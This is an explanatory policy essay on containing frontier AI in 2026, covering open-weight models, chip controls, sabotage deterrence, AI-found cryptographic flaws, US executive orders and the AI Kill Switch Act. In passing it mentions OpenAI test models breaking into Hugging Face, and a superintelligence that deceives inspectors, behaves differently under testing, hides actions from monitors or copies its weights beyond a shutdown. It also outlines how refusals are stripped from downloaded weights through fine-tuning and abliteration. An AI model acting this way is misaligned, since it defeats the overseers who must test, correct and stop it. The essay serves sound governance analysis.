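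In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on an index of general ability that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiles from many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days until open-weight models reached scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap in hacking skills seems wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's comparison for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

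These figures come from different measurements, so the 93 days in December do not show that the gap has shrunk since the spring. They also cover only released models, so a developer that keeps its best model to itself has a longer lead than the figures suggest, at least until somebody steals or distils the model.

Closed competitors can catch up sooner. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI arguably took only three months, since Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by the start of September.

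### Why refusals do not survive a download

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers and account checks, just as a thief can. The tendency to refuse is trained into the weights, so it comes with the download, but a little more training on examples of obedience can remove it for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. People can also find the internal signal that accompanies refusals and edit the model to stop producing that signal, a method called abliteration. The model still has the dangerous knowledge afterwards, because learning to refuse never removed it. Once one person publishes an altered copy, others can use it without knowing how to make one.

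The most promising safeguard for open weights is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training text, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and then trying to put the knowledge back. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. Safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models did no worse in unrelated subjects.

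Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous material given to them in a prompt, so an attacker with the right papers could supply what the developer had removed. The models were also small, and a state could train one on far more than 300 million tokens. The January 2026 finding that filters work better on individual tokens than on whole documents should make the method less wasteful, but it doesn't solve either problem. Filtering also wouldn't help much with the flaw-finding model, because it needs to understand how programs fail in order to repair them, and a criminal could use the same knowledge to attack them.

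### Treating chips like uranium

If a system's safeguards do not carry over when its weights are shared, governments can try to prevent malicious people from building or obtaining an equal system. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends that governments block such people's access to large computing clusters and limit the open release of the most powerful models.

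*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest plan for doing this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who predicted guarded computers on army bases, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Few companies can make the chips, which are physical objects that officials can count. Chips also largely determine what a developer can build. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its test results.

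Their licensing scheme would work like this:

1. A company that wants to sell advanced chips applies for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer.
2. Buyers with a good record can get exemptions, but must report every resale or move.
3. Inspectors visit data centres, and cameras that reveal tampering confirm between visits that the chips are still there.
4. Officials watch the owner destroy obsolete chips, so that nobody quietly resells them.

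A chip could also reveal its location by answering signals from computers at known places. The delay would show how far away it could be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer unless another device near the computer answered in its place. To prevent that, each chip would need a secret key that nobody can extract. A chip in the wrong country could then switch off its main functions.

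These controls do more to slow a rival developer than to stop a criminal. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but running one takes far fewer. If somebody publishes the weights of an equal model, a criminal gang needs only enough chips to run it, and may be able to rent them.

The delay for developers is also temporary. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a group that can get only a sixteenth of the chips it needs today would have to wait four halvings, or 32 months. In practice the delay may be much shorter. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that export controls and the campaign against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

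### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues aim chip controls mainly at terrorists and small rogue states, and do not expect these controls to settle the contest between great powers. In that contest, they worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI. If this made research ten times as fast, a developer could fit a decade of progress into a year, and a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old speed. Officials who feared falling that far behind might accept a high risk of losing control of the AI.

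Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's rivals would stop it from building a superintelligence. They would have good reason to sabotage the project, because the state could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Since every government can work this out, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

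Rivals would start with espionage and might then secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre. Putting the machines underground would be a poor defence, because construction would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a national superintelligence project in a desert compound, like the bases Schmidt had predicted, would be easy to see from space and invite attack.

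The plan requires governments to know how close their rivals are to building a superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold questions whether they can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). From the outside, a data centre training a superintelligence may look like one answering customers' questions. The decisive step could also be a better method that only a few researchers know about. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, but acting on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary AI system.

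This problem is worse under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) than under mutual assured destruction, because a state has to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, instead of retaliating after an obvious attack. The strike may not gain the state much, since the engineers would probably still have their knowledge and a copy of the weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each kind of sabotage means, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks an ordinary one by mistake. They see the stand-off as a way to postpone superintelligence until states can agree on something better. An open release would end the stand-off, because saboteurs can disable a few large data centres but not a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

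### Could states check that others keep an agreement?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secretly continuing. A treaty therefore needs a way to detect cheating.

Inspectors could start by counting and locating a country's chips, using the licences, cameras and location signals meant to stop smuggling. Satellites can reveal large data centres that a government has not declared. Even an incomplete count would slow a secret training run. If inspectors could account for 95% of a country's chips, a run that would have occupied all of them for a month would take the hidden 5% about 20 months, assuming the work divides evenly. Spies and whistleblowers would then have more time to notice it, although better training methods would shorten the 20 months.

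It is much harder to check what the declared chips are doing, because the same machines can train a forbidden model or serve customers. An inspector could find out by reading the code, but would also learn the developer's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending an AI instead, which would examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the developer was following the rules. They call this idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, and a superintelligence hiding something might be able to deceive it.

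No agreement of this kind exists. The closest recent attempt is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

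The signers promise to:

- develop a common framework for testing frontier models, and publish the findings that are not sensitive
- comply with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise
- share information about serious incidents
- give whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns.

The developers also promise to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They commit to having a way to shut down any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This shutdown commitment would cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

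It would not cover a model that people have downloaded, because the developer no longer controls that model's operation. The signers only "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, and they want to preserve the benefits of open release. They do not promise to withhold any model, however dangerous.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text omits the word. The Dutch text calls for independent evaluation, but not for counting chips or inspecting data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and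 neither did China, Google or Meta. Several of the developers most likely to build or release an equal system have therefore made no commitments under it.

### Defending where attacks land

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be at the points that criminals attack. They accept that refusals deter casual offenders, but they consider training a model to refuse inherently brittle, because the model rarely has enough information about its user. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a sales campaign from a fraud, whereas the recipient's email filter can examine the sender and the link. The filter works equally well whether the email came from a guarded model, an open-weight model or a person, so it still works after someone releases an equal system.

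They also think that resilience often requires making powerful AI more widely available, because defenders need it and concentrated power is itself dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread a technology freely only if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer differs between fields.

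If someone else builds an equal system, a software flaw remains dangerous for as long as it takes to find it, repair it and install the update, minus the defenders' head start. Suppose defenders get a flaw-finding model 200 days before criminals get an equal one. If defenders need 60 days to find and repair a flaw, and users install the update within 14 days, the flaw is gone at least 126 days before criminals get their model. A water company that takes five years to install the same update would be exposed to criminals with that model for more than four and a half years.

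Such delays are common in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some systems can't stop for an update, some depend on old programs, and some run software whose maker has gone out of business. A browser is easier to protect because it receives frequent updates.

A published security fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they don't need a model that could have found it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Finding flaws before attackers do therefore helps defenders little unless the fixes reach users quickly.

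Defenders have had plenty of warning about AI-powered attacks. In June, intelligence agencies said these attacks were months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August open letter in which more than 100 companies gave a similar warning and said they expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. An extract in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

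Anthropic is shifting its help for defenders from finding flaws to repairing them. Many of its Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write repairs and check new code before release. Such models can also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors. Anthropic hopes this will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. This could happen if a model can find nearly all the flaws in a program before its release, because an attacker with an equal model would then have little left to find. The water company would not benefit until somebody replaced its old software.

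Biology is less favourable to defenders. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, while a virus spreads by itself. Stopping an attacker before he has the virus is therefore important, for example by screening DNA orders. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested such screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that the DNA looked unfamiliar but the protein might still work. Screening programs missed many of the new sequences. After an update, they caught about 97% of those most likely to work.

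An attacker can try several suppliers, though. If ten companies each independently missed 3% of disguised orders, somebody who sent the same disguised order to all ten would have a 26% chance of getting it past at least one. Companies could prevent much of this by telling one another about refused orders. But attackers could still bypass the screening if a single supplier did none, much as a single unguarded model lets people bypass the restrictions on all the others.

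Narayanan and Kapoor do not believe in superintelligence as people usually describe it, so they designed their approach for AI that people use as a tool. A superintelligence could attack in ways that no filter or screening program anticipates. Defenders with their own superintelligence might think of the same attacks first, but they would still have to persuade organizations such as water companies to install the necessary updates.

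### The dispute over AI and encryption

The encryption that protects bank payments and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. An AI that finds a shortcut creates an unusual containment problem, because a thief would need only a description of the method, not the model's weights.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two such shortcuts found by Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved attacks on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there was hardly a better time for AI to gain this skill, because governments and companies are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, and it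 is better to find a bad scheme before everyone adopts it. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that encryption could use.

The next discoveries did affect systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had reported similar but lesser progress to the government.

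Official warnings issued three days earlier were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

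The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed these reports and says it is not slowing AI.

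There is a reasonable case for a pause, whatever the agency asked for. Nobody can steal a mathematical method before it is discovered, and such a method is much easier to smuggle out of a company than a huge file of weights.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure that gives defenders time to prepare, but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She doesn't think anyone can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. If the leading laboratories stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries may find the same ones while defenders know nothing about them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

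The events support her on one important point. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and a third was making progress. Rivals are also only months behind in general ability, so a pause by American companies would probably not keep such discoveries out of other hands for long. The NSA reportedly fears theft, which could give someone the method immediately, whereas a rival would need time to find it. A pause is therefore most useful if theft is likely and independent discovery is years away, but independent discovery seems closer than that. A pause would also do nothing to protect discoveries the companies have already made.

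The companies have kept the discoveries secret without announcing a halt to the research. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards so that their models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This largely follows Goldwasser's distinction, but it limits the open scrutiny she values. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outside cryptographers can't check the findings. Green's July post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running the code, whereas subtler results often need experts to check exactly what a proof has shown. The new safeguards may also hinder researchers who want to use the models to test the replacement schemes.

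Unlike Firefox's developers, defenders here can install the replacement without learning what was wrong with the original, so the repair doesn't reveal the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the official post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Researchers are examining those standards too. On 30 November, Anthropic published new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum cryptography. The results include a quantum attack, but Goldwasser judged that it would need resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. If a superintelligence broke the new standards as well, defenders might have no replacement ready.

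Even with a sound replacement, there is little time to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected moving their own systems to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. That is up to seven months after their statement, about as long as closed models' lead over open-weight ones in hacking. Critical systems will move sooner, and rivals may need longer to match the companies' unreleased models. But most hospitals and banks have less expertise than the companies that found the weaknesses, so they will probably take longer to switch. Switching also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and is storing until it can read them.

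## What powers do governments have over such systems?

Companies chose most of the safeguards described so far and can drop them. Governments can make safeguards compulsory. They can require reports and tests to find out what a developer has built. They can also permit or refuse a system's release, stop it once it is running, and punish the people responsible for harm.

Congress has not agreed on a general AI law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that this leaves state laws and general statutes not written for AI. For the most capable models, the federal government has relied on executive orders, export controls and agreements with companies.

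| Power | Main example in the United States | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| See | Voluntary testing under an executive order of June 2026 | Misuse for hacking |
| Permit | No formal licence, but officials have held back models from two companies | Misuse |
| Stop | Export controls, and a proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Misuse (export controls); mainly misalignment (the bill) |
| Punish | Criminal law for users, fines for developers | Misuse (criminal law); both (fines) |

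### Thirty days with a new model

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary procedure:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
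2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

A draft in May had allowed 90 days. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited AI executives to the signing, but called it off after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. A source told Axios that Sacks then secured the shorter period and kept the procedure voluntary, although some people had pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

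The test covers only one kind of misuse. A model that could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The test is also poorly suited to finding misalignment, because it measures skill and can't show whether a model would attack someone without instructions. It comes late for that purpose too. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a superintelligence could do harm long before its developer planned to release it.

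The US government tests some models under separate agreements. In May, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) notes that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has carried out more than 40 evaluations.

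The administration had finalised the framework for the June procedure by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one detail of it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any such ban can't be absolute, because UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 this autumn.

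On 29 September, Trump announced a separate, voluntary accord with AI companies. It will include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies also agreed to independent audits and to safeguards that prevent AI systems from hacking into other systems, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026). Those safeguards could restrain a misaligned model as well as a criminal user, so in this respect the accord goes further than the June order. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

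The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The new term applies to existing AI systems, not to superintelligence in the usual sense. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that a new "super intelligence" task force has to reconcile Cabinet members who disagree fiercely about AI. The task force first met in October. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) describes its aim as regulating AI without losing America's lead.

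### Does the United States now license AI models?

The June order explicitly states that nothing in its testing procedure authorises a compulsory licence. But a directive imposing a licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence from the Commerce Department before it could provide the models to any foreign person.

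Officials used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The concern was misuse. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Sacks said the method could make a "cyber weapon" work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the method minor. The department later let specific trusted partners use the models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days.

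On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. On 8 July, news reports said that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, his fullest account, Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. A company that has watched the government cut off a competitor's model is not really free to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the order would work as an involuntary licensing system.

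The events of June and July support the view that companies need permission. They are weaker evidence about the period since, because both happened before the administration finalised the framework, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. If companies do need permission, the arrangement lacks much of what makes an ordinary licence tolerable, since an applicant for one can usually read the standard and challenge a refusal in court.

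The export-control order may also have been unlawful. The Commerce Department's rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a customer of Fable 5 sends questions and gets answers without receiving the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rules do not count "theoretical or potential access" as a release. The department could reply that customers can use the answers to train a similar model. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original code from it.

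On 23 June, an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued, arguing that no law authorized the order. If the courts agree, the government will lose its fastest way to stop misuse of a model that runs on its developer's computers. Its power over a model's weights is more secure. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export controls most clearly, since they are the technology itself.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

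Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the bill's text is narrower, because the government could use it only after an incident.

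The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others, for example over the internet, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Academic and non-commercial systems are exempt, and the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the system and shut it down completely. They would have to report incidents within 15 days. The department must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

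The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to act if any of these had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage
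- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers mostly describe misalignment. If a criminal persuaded the flaw-finding model to attack a hospital, the model would be doing what its user wanted. The second trigger might still apply, since the developer would not have intended the attack, but only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill also has a standing requirement that companies be able to suspend accounts that may be breaking the law, which would do more against misuse.

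OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the bill's exception for testing covers the incident. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not require to take place in a controlled environment.

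A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The $20 million penalty is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year. It is only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion a year, which might be willing to pay it for a while.

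A shutdown order binds a company, so it works only while the company controls the system. If a superintelligence had already copied its weights to a computer elsewhere, the copy would keep running even if the developer fully obeyed the order. If a system successfully concealed its actions, the government would not know to issue an order. The revenue threshold would also exempt a company that built a superintelligence before selling anything.

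In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that recent hacks by AI agents had made the bill urgent. The bill is not yet law, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Penalties, and the laws already in force

The June executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This relies on existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, so it needs no new legislation. Prosecution addresses only misuse, because nobody can prosecute an AI system. It can deter someone who steals for profit, but not the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even if they would die too.

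Penalties for developers can reduce both dangers by making carelessness expensive. They work less well for the worst cases, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Several laws therefore also require developers to take precautions.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
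| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, as in California | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |

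LawAI, a research institute, describes the EU AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically to govern AI. The Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and the code of practice they can follow to comply covers both misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons, and loss of control. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that does not comply. These powers are closer to a power to stop a model than anything in the two state laws. The Act reaches American companies because it applies to any model they offer in the EU.

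California's law mainly gives the state information about the risks of AI systems. Developers must disclose how they assess catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with biological weapons and a model that evades its developer's control. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous system before its release, which the June executive order was not designed to do. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But a $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, and the law does not let the state refuse a release.

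New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, the newsletter Transformer reported that the governor was trying to make the bill more like California's law, and the version she accepted dropped that ban.

Congress could override both state laws. An executive order of December 2025 sought to override state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to adopt a uniform national standard, according to the Hoover Institution. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws. Transformer doubted the draft's prospects in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting duties, officials would know less about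 the most capable models than they do now.

China has binding rules for AI but no general AI law. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules resemble licensing, but they mainly concern the content a system produces for the public, and much less whether it could help build a weapon or escape control. The government has promised to speed up AI legislation.

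### Objections, and a proposed agency

Several critics of these powers accept that governments need some control, but think current officials lack the knowledge to use it well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, which Rasser puts at roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Proposals to equip it properly would cost between $84 million and $100 million a year. That is little compared with what the companies under review spend, but money alone would not make the centre independent, because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at any time.

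The NSA has more technical expertise, and keeping the government's test of hacking ability secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to stay just below the threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because they already have secure buildings and clearances and do not depend on developers for money. The government would keep the test secret but publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

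Restrictions can also hurt the people who defend against cyberattacks. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that June's shutdown did so, even though it was meant to prevent such attacks. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* concludes that the shutdown did not improve safety. These objections apply more strongly to cutting off everyone than to blocking only suspicious requests.

Secret rules may favour large companies, which can talk to officials privately. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House left most open-source developers out of its preview of the AI review framework. The framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models, which would spare small developers the expense of a review but reduce scrutiny of models that nobody can recall after release. Regulating companies by size would also protect small developers.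 Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. That would place the burden on the companies best able to bear it, but would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous system.

Rasser's answer to most of these objections is an agency that Congress would create by law, with leaders on fixed terms and its own protected budget. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then impose a temporary measure, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The response would depend on the danger:

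- For a narrow way around the safeguards, the developer would have to repair them and monitor use.
- If the model gave moderate help with misuse, the developer would have to limit access and keep better records.
- A highly dangerous ability behind weak safeguards would lead to temporary restrictions.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

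The first response would have been enough if Anthropic's account of the June case was right, but the case called for one of the last two if Sacks was right. An agency could have found out whose account was right before cutting off every customer. Rasser expects the ordinary review to add little delay because it would run alongside the testing companies already do. Companies might still try to influence the agency, but he points out that the June shutdown was itself set off by a private report from one company's chief executive to a Cabinet secretary.

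Three days is not long to examine a frontier model. Rasser replies that the agency would compare the new claim with results from its own earlier tests. This should work for a new trick that gets a familiar model to help with hacking. It would work less well for a superintelligence, which might have recognised the earlier tests and behaved differently in them, or have abilities that the examiners did not know to look for. The agency could still check safeguards that it can understand without outthinking the system. For example, it could check whether the developer guards the weights, whether two people must approve any transfer and whether the shutdown mechanism works.

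## Who stops the people in control from misusing it?

Every safeguard described so far leaves someone in charge, whether of approving users, guarding the weights, deciding what the classifiers block or ordering a shutdown. Containment might keep a superintelligence away from criminals but leave it under the control of a chief executive or president who wants to use it against everyone else.

The main objection to containment is that the people in control could misuse the AI themselves. Governments carried out the worst mass killings of the twentieth century. Limiting access to a short list of users excludes nearly all disturbed loners, but the people who remain have the most money, ambition and legal authority. The formula for many users doesn't capture this, because one person on a short list may be far more dangerous than an average customer.

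### Taking power without followers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out this danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the 2025 Forethought report that warned of secretly loyal military robots. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the report, begins with how people stage coups without AI, which is also where the argument starts:

1. Nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Soldiers have to carry the weapons, officials have to run the ministries, and workers have to keep the economy going.
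2. Enough refusals from these people can defeat a plot.
3. AI systems that did their jobs as well as they do would make their refusals irrelevant.
4. Whoever controls the AI systems could make them obey one person.
5. A small group, or even one person, could then take power, including in an established democracy.

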